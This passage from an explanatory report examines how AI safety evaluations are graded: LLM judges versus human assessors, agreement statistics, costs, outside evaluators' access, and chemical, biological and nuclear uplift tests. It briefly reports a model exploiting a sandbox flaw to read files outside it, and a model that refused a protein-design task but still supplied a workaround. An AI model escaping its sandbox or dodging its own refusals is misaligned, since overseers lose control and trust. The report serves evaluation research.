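Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own count of each label but assigned the labels at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here both graders would choose "violation" by chance on 0.02 × 0.02 of the answers and "acceptable" on 0.98 × 0.98, so *p*ₑ is 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, compared with 0 for the program that passes everything.

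If each grader had instead marked 500 violations, with 490 in common, agreement would again be 98%. Kappa would be 0.96, and the judge would have missed only 2% of the violations.

In the first example, the judge's violation rate matches the correct rate of 2% because its ten false alarms cancel out its ten misses. A developer who only wants the rate may never notice the errors, but one who wants to read and fix the failures will find that half of the flagged answers are harmless. There is also no reason to expect the errors to cancel out on the next model, so some evaluators correct the rate using a human-checked sample.

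Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of violations even if the judge stays the same. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity gets a kappa of 0.89 when half the answers are violations and 0.75 when 2% are. Sensitivity and specificity, reported with the number of violations behind them, are more informative, but kappa works well for comparisons within one set of answers. In the Korean and English test by Lee and colleagues, the best panel of three judges had a kappa of 0.736 with human labels, compared with 0.874 between two people.

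### Six judges in six languages

In May 2026, researchers at Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study of how consistent LLM judges are. Of the study's 356 prompts, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and the other 56 concerned overt harm, including violence and crime. GPT-4o mini responded to every prompt, and the researchers used Google Translate to put the prompts and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six LLM judges then answered six yes/no questions about each response.

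The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two graders. These are the results between the six judges in English for four of the questions:

| Question | Regulated advice: agreement | Alpha | Overt harm: agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the answer safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
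| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |

The judges' raw agreement on helpfulness was almost the same for overt-harm and regulated-advice prompts, but alpha was four times as high for overt harm. The judges called nearly all the regulated advice helpful, so they would have agreed on most of it by chance.

Raw agreement and alpha differed most sharply when Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts across the six languages. On whether the model had refused to give regulated advice, two of the judges, Command A and Gemma 3, agreed with themselves 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00. One "refused" verdict among 1,800 would produce exactly these figures. Because there were almost no refusals to recognise, neither figure shows how reliably the judges recognise them.

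The disagreement about safety is more serious. Unlike the other five judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the ground that a model should not give it. This looks like a difference in policy that the instructions left unresolved. Requests about laboratory methods or security tools may cause similar disagreements, because whether an answer is acceptable can also depend on who should receive it.

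Judges were more consistent on overtly harmful prompts, but GPT-4o mini mostly refused these or gave standard warnings, so the high agreement mainly shows that judges can recognise a refusal. Even so, agreement on the safety verdict (alpha) fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu. No person labelled the answers, so the study can't show which judge was right.

When grading answers in English and Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. In one case, it marked the Hindi version of an answer unsafe for lacking a warning but passed the English version, which lacked the same warning.

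### Three judges that seldom agreed

Agreement was much lower in a November 2026 paper, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which tested a patch meant to restore safe behaviour in models that other people had retrained. Three LLM judges labelled 275,966 answers, and all three gave the same label on only 22.4% of them. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would all agree 25% of the time.

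The judges were Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Qwen and Llama agreed on 53.5% of the answers, Llama and Gemma on 49.0%, and Qwen and Gemma on 36.2%. Random errors alone would not push agreement so far below 50%, so Qwen and Gemma, the largest and smallest judges, must have been biased in different directions or used the labels differently.

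The figures also imply that there were more than two labels. With only two labels, at least two of the three judges must agree on every answer, so the pairwise agreement rates add up to 100% plus twice the unanimous share. That would be 144.8% here, but the reported rates add up to 138.7%. The difference means that the judges gave three different labels on about 6% of the answers.

Weak judges probably explain much of the disagreement. When Han and Takahashi recalculated the results with one judge at a time, the choice of judge could reverse the conclusion about whether the patch had made models safer. The graders in *Style Over Substance* were mostly stronger, and all eight agreed more than twice as often as the judges in the patch study, even though one was a phrase matcher. They also had easier answers to grade. Most of the models in the patch study had only one or two billion parameters,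 and small models often give rambling answers. Some answers that opened with an apology were labeled as successful attacks, and some that opened with instructions were labeled as refusals.

Mixed rubrics are a less convincing explanation. The answers came from 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, cyber misuse, false refusals and general knowledge, and a label such as "refusal" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. But unanimity was higher on the multiple-choice questions than on the open-ended safety and cyber prompts, so including both raised the average above the level for the open-ended answers, which matter most here. Differences between the rubrics for the open-ended prompts may still have contributed. Han and Takahashi had no human-labelled sample, so nobody can tell precisely how much each explanation contributed.

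They used the majority label and treated their effect sizes as indicating only the direction of the effects. A majority vote is a weak remedy here because the two smaller judges outvoted the largest on 26.6% of the answers.

### When the judge refuses, or shares the model's blind spots

An LLM judge has usually had refusal training itself, so it may decline to grade the answers that matter most. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a test in which Claude refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the tested model had answered. The software still averaged the other four scores, and the original results did not show that two were missing.

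Missing grades bias the result if the judge refuses to grade violations more often than acceptable answers, as one judge did in *UDHRBench*. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are violations, and a judge refuses to grade 30 of them and 10 of the acceptable answers. If it grades the other 960 perfectly, it finds 20 violations and reports a rate of 2.1%, though the true rate is 5%. If the evaluator also reports the 40 missing grades, readers can work out that the true rate is between 2% and 6%.

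Some models refuse to grade harmful text, which can also distort the choice of judge. Lee and colleagues tested 24 judge set-ups on requests about weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive information. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge, but it graded only 77.4% of the items because it refused the rest. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost as accurate and graded all of them. A developer could avoid the problem by using a helpful-only model as the judge. Outside evaluators seldom have one, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful text to commercial models often led to account suspensions.

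A judge can also have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it grades. If neither can recognize that a chemistry step is dangerous, the model may provide it and the judge will mark the answer as safe. The judge may also rate a useless answer as serious help when both make the same factual error. Weapons questions were the hardest for the judges Lee and colleagues tested. The best judge scored 0.807 on weapons and 0.891 on political violence, on a scale that combines sensitivity and precision, where 1 is perfect.

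The risk is greatest when the same model writes and judges the answers. In the Canadian and Singaporean study, GPT-4o mini judged its own answers and gave all the regulated advice the same safety verdict in all six languages. It may have been biased towards its own work, as other researchers have found with LLM judges, or it may just have a lenient threshold, since several other judges varied their verdicts almost as little.

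Evaluators often combine judges from different companies in the hope that their errors won't coincide. In FORTRESS, three such judges individually matched the human labels on 85.5% to 87.6% of verdicts for weapons prompts. If their errors had been independent, their majority verdict would have matched about 95% of the time. It matched 88.4% of the time, so the judges mostly made the same mistakes, or some of the human labels they disagreed with were wrong.

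## What human assessors do, and what they cost

Developers measure an automated grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so the measured error rates are only as accurate as the labels. The labelers range from crowd workers with no special training to a few specialists in pathogens or chemical weapons. Many also design tests, attack the model, or read transcripts that software has flagged.

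### Who does which job

Crowd workers do short paid tasks through online platforms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, they choose between models' answers, evaluate safety and try to make models fail. They can tell whether an answer refuses a request or threatens someone, but few could tell whether a laboratory procedure would work.

Professional red teamers are trained in attacking models rather than in any one subject. *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Slack, Wang and colleagues, describes how Scale AI organised this work when GPT-4 was among the best models. Scale AI's red teamers, whom it calls generalists, study a particular model, look for its weaknesses and write new attacks. They also check the verdicts an LLM judge was least confident about and a sample of the rest. When an attack succeeds in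 a specialised field, they decide whether to pass it to an expert.

Experts in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics check how harmful those successes are, for instance whether an answer leaves out an essential detail. They then develop the attacks further or devise their own. In Scale AI's experiments, the generalists succeeded most often, in 80% of attempts, but the experts produced the most harmful attacks, helped by earlier successes from software and generalists. The figures matter less than the division of labour, because Scale AI sells this kind of testing and the models are now old.

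Experts also write and review the tests, as BioTIER's fifteen specialists did, and score a model's help against a rubric. Anthropic's experts gave two scores to each weapons scenario they developed with Mythos 5.1. The uplift score runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. The feasibility score runs from 0 to 3 and measures how complete and workable the plan is. The scores are separate because a model can add a lot to a plan that would still fail.

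Anthropic used non-experts too. It found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A panel of only experts could therefore overestimate how far a novice would get.

### A sound grading procedure

People who grade language models' answers need a written policy and some practice on answers that experienced staff have already graded. Before they start, software removes the model's name, its version and any earlier verdict from each answer, and shuffles the answers. This is called blind marking, and it stops graders from giving a supposedly safer model the benefit of the doubt. It is never perfect, because a grader who has read enough answers may recognise a model's style.

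Two people separately grade each of 500 answers. If they agree on 460, a third person, the adjudicator, reads the other 40, chooses a label for each and records the reason. That takes 1,040 readings, compared with 1,500 if three people read everything. The adjudicator should also read a random sample of the 460, since two graders can agree and both be wrong. The developer should publish the agreement rate from before adjudication, because the final labels don't show how often the graders disagreed.

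Who should settle a disagreement between assessors depends on what they disagree about. If two chemists disagree about whether a reaction would work, the developer needs better evidence or a more specialised chemist. If they disagree about whether the policy allows a general explanation, the people who wrote the policy should decide and then clarify the text.

One of Anthropic's exercises followed part of this procedure. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an engineered pathogen. The same independent experts graded all five teams' plans, so no team could lose marks by getting a stricter grader.

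The weapons scenarios had weaker controls. The experts rated scenarios they had produced themselves, and some compared Mythos 5.1 with an earlier model they had also tested. One chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 for uplift, while two others thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. If all three had also graded the same transcripts, Anthropic could have learned whether they had received different help or had judged similar help differently.

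### How often people agree

Even with a good procedure, a human label is a judgement that can be wrong. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, measured this in a study of 15 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Two LLM judges scored both the working and the final answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. Three people scored 80 samples in the same way. Li and colleagues then calculated Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, for each pair of graders and averaged the results:

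| Text | Between two people | Between a judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 0.683 | 0.741 |
| Reasoning | 0.623 | 0.708 |

The people agreed with the judges more than with each other, possibly because the judges were more accurate. If two people each label 90% of answers correctly and make their errors independently, they will agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that labels 95% correctly, also with independent errors, will agree with each person on 86%.

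The same pattern could come from shared mistakes. If the judge and most people are fooled by confident but useless chemistry, they will agree and be wrong. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations, so an evaluator would need a more reliable standard, such as a specialist's analysis or a laboratory result.

In the Korean and English test by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, two people agreed with each other more than the best panel of judges agreed with human labels. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues used specific yes/no questions for each prompt, whereas the graders in *Chain of Risk* had to apply general principles such as "legal compliance" to any text.

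Li and colleagues conclude that their judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgements. The sample is large enough to rule out a badly broken judge, such as one that flags almost everything, and suggests that people and models can apply the rubric in broadly similar ways. The sample is weak evidence about weapons or child exploitation. The 80 samples included both reasoning and final answers, so if the split was even, 0.741 was calculated from about 40 answers.

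Each sample received a score on all twenty principles, for a total of 1,600 scores, but many of these were probably easy to assign, since graders can readily agree that a text about lock-picking poses no risk to the environment. If the samples were spread evenly across the principles, only four would have been mainly about child safety. A judge that graded all four correctly could still have an error rate of up to 53% on such texts, at 95% confidence. Bioweapons share a single principle with unethical research.

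The study also identifies its three human graders only as Person1, Person2 and Person3, so readers can't tell from their agreement how well specialists would agree. To validate an automated judge for weapons evaluations, a developer needs answers about weapons and people qualified to grade them.

### Hours, money and scarce expertise

LLM judges are cheap by comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If a judge read 2,000 tokens for each answer, including the policy and the request, and wrote 200, grading 1,000 answers would cost $16 for input and $8 for output, or $24 in total. If the judge reasoned at length and wrote 2,000 tokens for each answer, the total would be $96.

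At three minutes per answer, two people need a combined 100 hours to each grade the same 1,000 answers, before any adjudication. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that is $10,000, or roughly 100 to 400 times the cost of the judge. Dev and colleagues measured an even larger gap between their best autograder and the research assistants.

Human checking costs even more when violations are rare. An evaluator needs roughly 140 real violations to estimate a judge's sensitivity to within about five percentage points, if the true figure is near 90%. If 2% of answers are violations, a random sample would need 7,000 answers to contain that many. Two graders who each spent three minutes on every answer would need 700 hours in total. Evaluators can save time by sampling more of the answers that are likely to be violations, but they then have to correct for this when they calculate the rate.

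Money can't always buy the necessary expertise. Anthropic's crop exercise used 80 hours of biologists' time to produce five plans, not counting the other team members or the graders. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials and other high-effort work for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. Slack and colleagues reserved their few experts for the most valuable tasks. Government evaluators also compete for staff with the companies they test, and AISI pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

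Secrecy further reduces the number of suitable people. Governments classify much of the detailed knowledge about nuclear weapons, so a grader may need a security clearance to know whether an answer is correct. If the developer's staff have no clearance, the grader may be able to tell them that the model failed a test but not which detail made its answer dangerous.

### The cost to the assessors

People who grade violent, abusive or sexual material may suffer distress, and careful procedures can increase their exposure by having two or three people read the same text. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that commit to safe workplace practices, and that its contracts include wellness standards for crowd workers. The card's section on crowd workers has no figures on hours of exposure, pay or psychological harm, so readers can't tell how well the standards work.

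Employers can limit shifts, let workers decline certain subjects without losing pay, and provide counselling. They can also have software do the first reading, but this concentrates the worst material. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are violations, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It will flag about 28 answers, of which 18 are violations. A person who reads only the flagged answers sees 18 violations instead of 20, but violations make up 65% of what they read instead of 2%. The two violations the software missed will go unnoticed unless somebody reads a sample of the answers it passed.

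For sexual material involving children, the law may also restrict who can produce or view what a test generates.

### Access for outside evaluators

Developers choose most of the people who test their models. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also used outside evaluators, whose findings contribute to its launch decisions. One outside evaluator saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

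The AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most experienced outside evaluators. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, including their cyber, chemistry and biology capabilities. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and relies on developers' goodwill.

That proved to be a serious weakness in September 2026. On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first reported case of Anthropic leaving AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them.

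The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's sources, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request to Kelly before the article appeared.

The US government soon changed course. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The UK government confirmed the next day that pre-release testing would continue (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but cautious about whether the arrangement would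 last. AISI has since published results from pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. It seems to have lasted longer for Anthropic's models, since Kelly had reported the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 more than a month before the reversal. Testing after release is a poor substitute because outsiders may then have only the public product, whose refusals can conceal a dangerous capability, and because users can already find the same problems by the time outsiders do.

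### Automated and manual work compared

The automated judges in *Chain of Risk* scored roughly 1.2 million texts, made up of the reasoning and answers from 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. People scored 80 texts, about one for every 15,000 that the judges scored.

Human red teaming is harder to repeat than an automated test, because the same experts will have had more practice by the time they test the next model, and new experts may have different skills or standards. Automated scores can also change. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology test, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order, though Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

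People may have lost some of their advantage over automated attacks in discovering new failures. Slack and colleagues found that automated attacks mostly revealed variations on known problems, but their experiments used only scanners that follow fixed rules. Today's attacking models can change their approach after each reply. People still contribute knowledge that the attacking model lacks, and they notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. In Anthropic's red teaming, reviewers found that some of the yields and doses Mythos 5.1 stated confidently were guesses.

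Automated tests also simplify the real task. Anthropic judged one test of political influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. It plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because the grader may reject workable approaches and accept unworkable designs. Its human red teamers used the model with web search and research tools, as an attacker might, but they rated their plans without anyone carrying them out.

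| | Automated work | Manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wide: about 1.2 million texts in the study by Li and colleagues | Narrow: 80 texts in the same study |
| Speed | Fast: less than a thousandth of the research assistants' time in the study by Dev and colleagues | Slow: 16 hours for each team in Anthropic's crop exercise, before grading |
| Cost of grading 1,000 answers | $24 to $96 at Anthropic's prices, under the assumptions above | About $10,000 for two graders at $100 an hour |
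| Repeatability | Fairly high: on repeated grading, GPT-4o mini changed 0.5% of its verdicts and DeepSeek 4.8% | Lower: kappa of 0.68 between people on final answers, and uplift scores from 0 to about 3 among three chemists |
| Discovery of new failures | Good for variations on known attacks, and improving as attacking models adapt | Better for specialised or unexpected failures: experts found the most harmful attacks in Slack and colleagues' experiments |
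| Realism | Limited by simulated targets and simplified grading | Closer to real use, but without real attackers or completed weapons |

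## Weapons: benchmarks, expert review and trials with people

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so they rely on substitutes, from multiple-choice exams to laboratory experiments with human participants. Exams are cheap to run and cover many subjects, but they bear little resemblance to a real attempt. Laboratory experiments come much closer, but they can take months and cover only a few tasks.

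### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | The model recognises correct facts | Whether it can apply them to a particular problem |
| Troubleshooting questions | The model can find the fault in an experiment that an expert has described | Whether a novice could describe the fault or act on the advice |
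| Long tasks graded by rubric | The model can write a mostly complete plan or design | Whether the plan would work |
| Expert review | Specialists find the help useful and the plan plausible | Whether the user would have done as well without the model |
| Uplift trial | People with the model do better than people without it | Whether the same holds for other tasks, users and models |

A model that fails a basic exam about pathogens is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through growing one, but a pass shows only that the model knows some of the facts. WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that someone could misuse. Meta's Muse Spark scored 88.4% on it and the company's older Llama 4 Maverick scored 85.9%, while experts who tried some of the questions scored about 60%. Current models now score too high for the test to rule out danger, and newer models score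 only slightly higher than older ones.

Models still score differently on troubleshooting questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many of them about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Muse Spark scored 49.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 26.1%. The test is hard partly because the model has to mark every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 20% when picking one answer out of five.

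A benchmark's question format can hide progress between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared two sets of VCT scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3. OpenAI had used an easier version with one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59%. In the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

Models now beat specialists on this test. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. The experts often answered only a subset of the questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

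Using such a model doesn't give a novice a virologist's skills. The expert who wrote each question had already noticed the problem, described it in technical terms and left out irrelevant details. A novice has to do all of that, judge whether the model's answer is right, and then carry it out by hand.

Building a weapon also takes many steps. If a project has ten independent steps and a person has an 80% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all ten is about 11%. At 90% per step, it is 35%, so modest help at every step could triple the chance of success. But if the person can't do one of the steps at all, help with the other nine makes no difference. An average score across hundreds of questions can't show which of these cases applies.

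Long tasks test whether a model can put the steps together. For example, RAND's autograder scores written laboratory protocols, and in some SecureBio tasks a model designs biological sequences with software tools. Refusals complicate the results. On one protein-design task, the GPT-5.5 version refused at the start of every run but still earned points because it then described an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

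Experts can look for abilities that can't be scored against an answer key. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. When they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a then-unpublished study. The scientists concluded that the model's high-level advice might help experienced people more than novices. Their conclusion is an informed opinion, since nobody in the exercise attempted the same work without the model.

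### Meta's tests of hard steps in weapons development

General biology tests measure many skills that are useful mainly for legitimate research. For the first Muse Spark, Meta tried to address this by working with the company Faculty to develop tasks on the practical obstacles attackers face. There were 16 biological tasks, 15 chemical tasks and 13 operational tasks, the last of which cover the non-scientific work behind an attack.

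Specialists first mapped how different attacks would proceed and picked out steps where a model might help. They favoured steps that were important, recurred across several kinds of attack, and could not already be completed by existing models. Because the results cover only this chosen set of hard steps, a score of 67% doesn't mean that the model can help with two-thirds of the work of making a weapon.

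For each task, Meta took up to ten answers in which the model had not refused. A judge scored each answer against a rubric that experts had written and checked, and Meta averaged the scores. Besides the "possibly enabling" label for at least 50% of the available points, it used a stricter one, "likely enabling", for 70% or more. The numbers of tasks that reached at least 50% were:

| Tasks | Muse Spark (helpful-only) | Open-weight model A | Open-weight model B | Open-weight model C |
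|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Operational | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Model C has fewer tasks because it refused some of them. Muse Spark reached the 70% mark on about five of the biological tasks.

The tests clearly separate the two stronger models from the two weaker ones, but they can't rank the top two. Even if the 15 chemical tasks were a random sample of all possible hard steps, a result of 10 out of 15 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 85%. The real uncertainty is larger, because several of the chemical tasks share a format, and a model that can do one can probably do the others.

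Meta's rubrics also listed "critical failures", errors serious enough to spoil an otherwise good answer. Meta left them out of the published results because the experts disagreed significantly about what should count. Leaving them out can greatly raise an answer's score. For example, an answer could earn 14 of 20 points despite containing a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail. The published method would score it 70% and count it towards "likely enabling", while a strict rule on critical failures would give it zero.

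Meta describes its results as a lower bound on performance because the models had no internet access, documents or other tools. That is reasonable for rubric scores, but the results may not be a lower bound on real help to an attacker, because leaving out the critical failures raises the estimate.

The choice of judge is another weakness. The tasks contain sensitive information, so Meta ran them on an isolated group of computers and couldn't send the answers to another company's model. It used model A to judge every answer, including model A's own, so model A's scores may be too high. In its account of these tests, Meta doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the experts.

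Meta also had a separate group of biosecurity and chemical security consultants review some of the tasks and Muse Spark's answers. They agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers if Meta released it without safeguards. Meta then classed the unprotected model as "high risk" because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. The tests support that cautious conclusion, and Meta would probably have come to it even if the model had reached the threshold on six chemical tasks instead of ten. The tests would be much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

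### How Anthropic weighed experts against automated tests

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model meets it if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports human-run and automated evaluations separately.

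The automated results were high on both questions. For known weapons, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On VCT, the model scored 0.58, more than twice the expert average. A third test, which Anthropic plans to retire, required DNA designs for ten pathogens, and the model met all the criteria for only one of them.

To assess the risk of new weapons, Anthropic used two harmless design problems with unpublished data. In one, the model had to work out from a small set of measurements how RNA sequences relate to an unnamed property, then design better sequences. Its average result beat at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had tried the same problem. In the other, it predicted which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and did better than a standard use of a specialised protein model.

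The model's results were less impressive in the evaluations run by people. Biologists who tried to develop attack scenarios with the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert put it at the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a dangerous agent. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible.

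Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, which concerns new weapons, mainly because the weaknesses that people had found outweighed the automated scores. The model produced few new ideas, accepted a user's poor framing of a problem, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and made plans that ignored limits on space or staff.

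That weighting is sensible in principle, because the design problems have a fixed goal and a numerical score, whereas someone developing a new weapon must also decide which goal is worth pursuing and notice when a plan is failing. But the human evidence is also flawed, because participants generally used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the final model. If so, the experts' ratings understate the risk from the final model. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

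The crop-protection exercise also gave evidence for the opposite conclusion. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is close to the capability CB-2 describes, in which a model makes up for missing specialists, but the task was defensive and no team worked without the model. Anthropic judged that the generalists largely closed the gap, though specialists kept a modest advantage in spotting technical problems.

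### Amazon's benchmarks and planning trial

At Amazon, a study with human participants raised the estimated risk. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) first reports automated tests, in which the new model performed much like its predecessor, Nova Premier. It scored 0.82 on WMDP-Bio (Premier scored 0.84) and 0.29 on VCT (Premier scored 0.30). The testing firm Nemesys Insights then ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below Amazon's overall threshold but improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks. Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring in response.

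The automated tests could not have found this problem, because all of them were about biology or chemistry.

Krishna and colleagues also take the results in the other three areas to confirm that Amazon's existing safeguards worked, but a trial can't show that by itself. People may gain nothing from a model because it refuses to help or because it has nothing useful to offer, and only a comparison with a helpful-only version would show which.

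In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues published a fuller account of such a trial, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They report a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights with 527 participants, but don't name the model. The firm and the radiological finding match those in the Nova 2.0 Lite assessment, but the number of participants doesn't, so it's unclear whether the two documents describe the same work.

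Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological parts had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each wrote an attack plan for a fictional character with a fixed budget. One group had only a search engine, and a second had the model from the start. A third used a search engine for six hours on the first day, then revised its plans with the model for four hours on the second. Specialists who didn't know which plans had involved the model scored each plan four to six times.

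Gupta and colleagues called an improvement "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale. The model also had to help both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. No group came back for a second day without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may reflect four more hours of work. Requiring an effect in both comparisons protects the final verdict from this problem, but the extra time could still affect findings that rest on revision alone, such as an improvement in the operational parts of chemical plans.

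| Area | Model-assisted plans with help rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Historical rate used as the threshold | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (delivering the material) | 17% | No |

The chemical row shows that a knowledgeable model does not necessarily provide uplift. Specialists rated the model's help as equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical plans, but the people who received it did not write materially better plans than those with a search engine. The search-engine group may have found equivalent information online, or the model group may have failed to use what the model gave them.

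The delivery estimates come from experts and cover only the plans made with the model, so they can't measure how much the model added. The thresholds, which Gupta and colleagues took from records of real plots, also vary widely. Three of 42 known radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, which sets a threshold of 7%, while 214 of 387 chemical plots did, which sets a threshold of 55%. The radiological plans would have fallen below the threshold for either chemistry or biology, so "above the threshold" represents a different level of danger in each area. This doesn't undermine the separate finding of uplift, which rests on a comparison between groups.

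Technical specialists put the average chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. The study used the lower figure, which kept the result under the 4% threshold. Averaging the two would have given about 11%.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In the nuclear part of Amazon's study, participants planned how to obtain nuclear material and smuggle it across a border, not how to design or build a weapon. The lack of material uplift therefore doesn't show whether the model could help with weapon design.

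Outsiders can check little of this work because secrecy limits who can grade the answers, and a developer can't publish its questions without drawing attention to the details that matter. Even the threshold in Amazon's nuclear test is hard to check, because the records behind it come from a private database at the University of Maryland. Gupta and colleagues based the threshold on 23 known thefts or transfers of highly dangerous material, of which authorities recovered 19. For the radiological test, they report that no result exceeded the thresholds in a retest after new safeguards, but they give no figures for the retest.

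### Novices in a real laboratory

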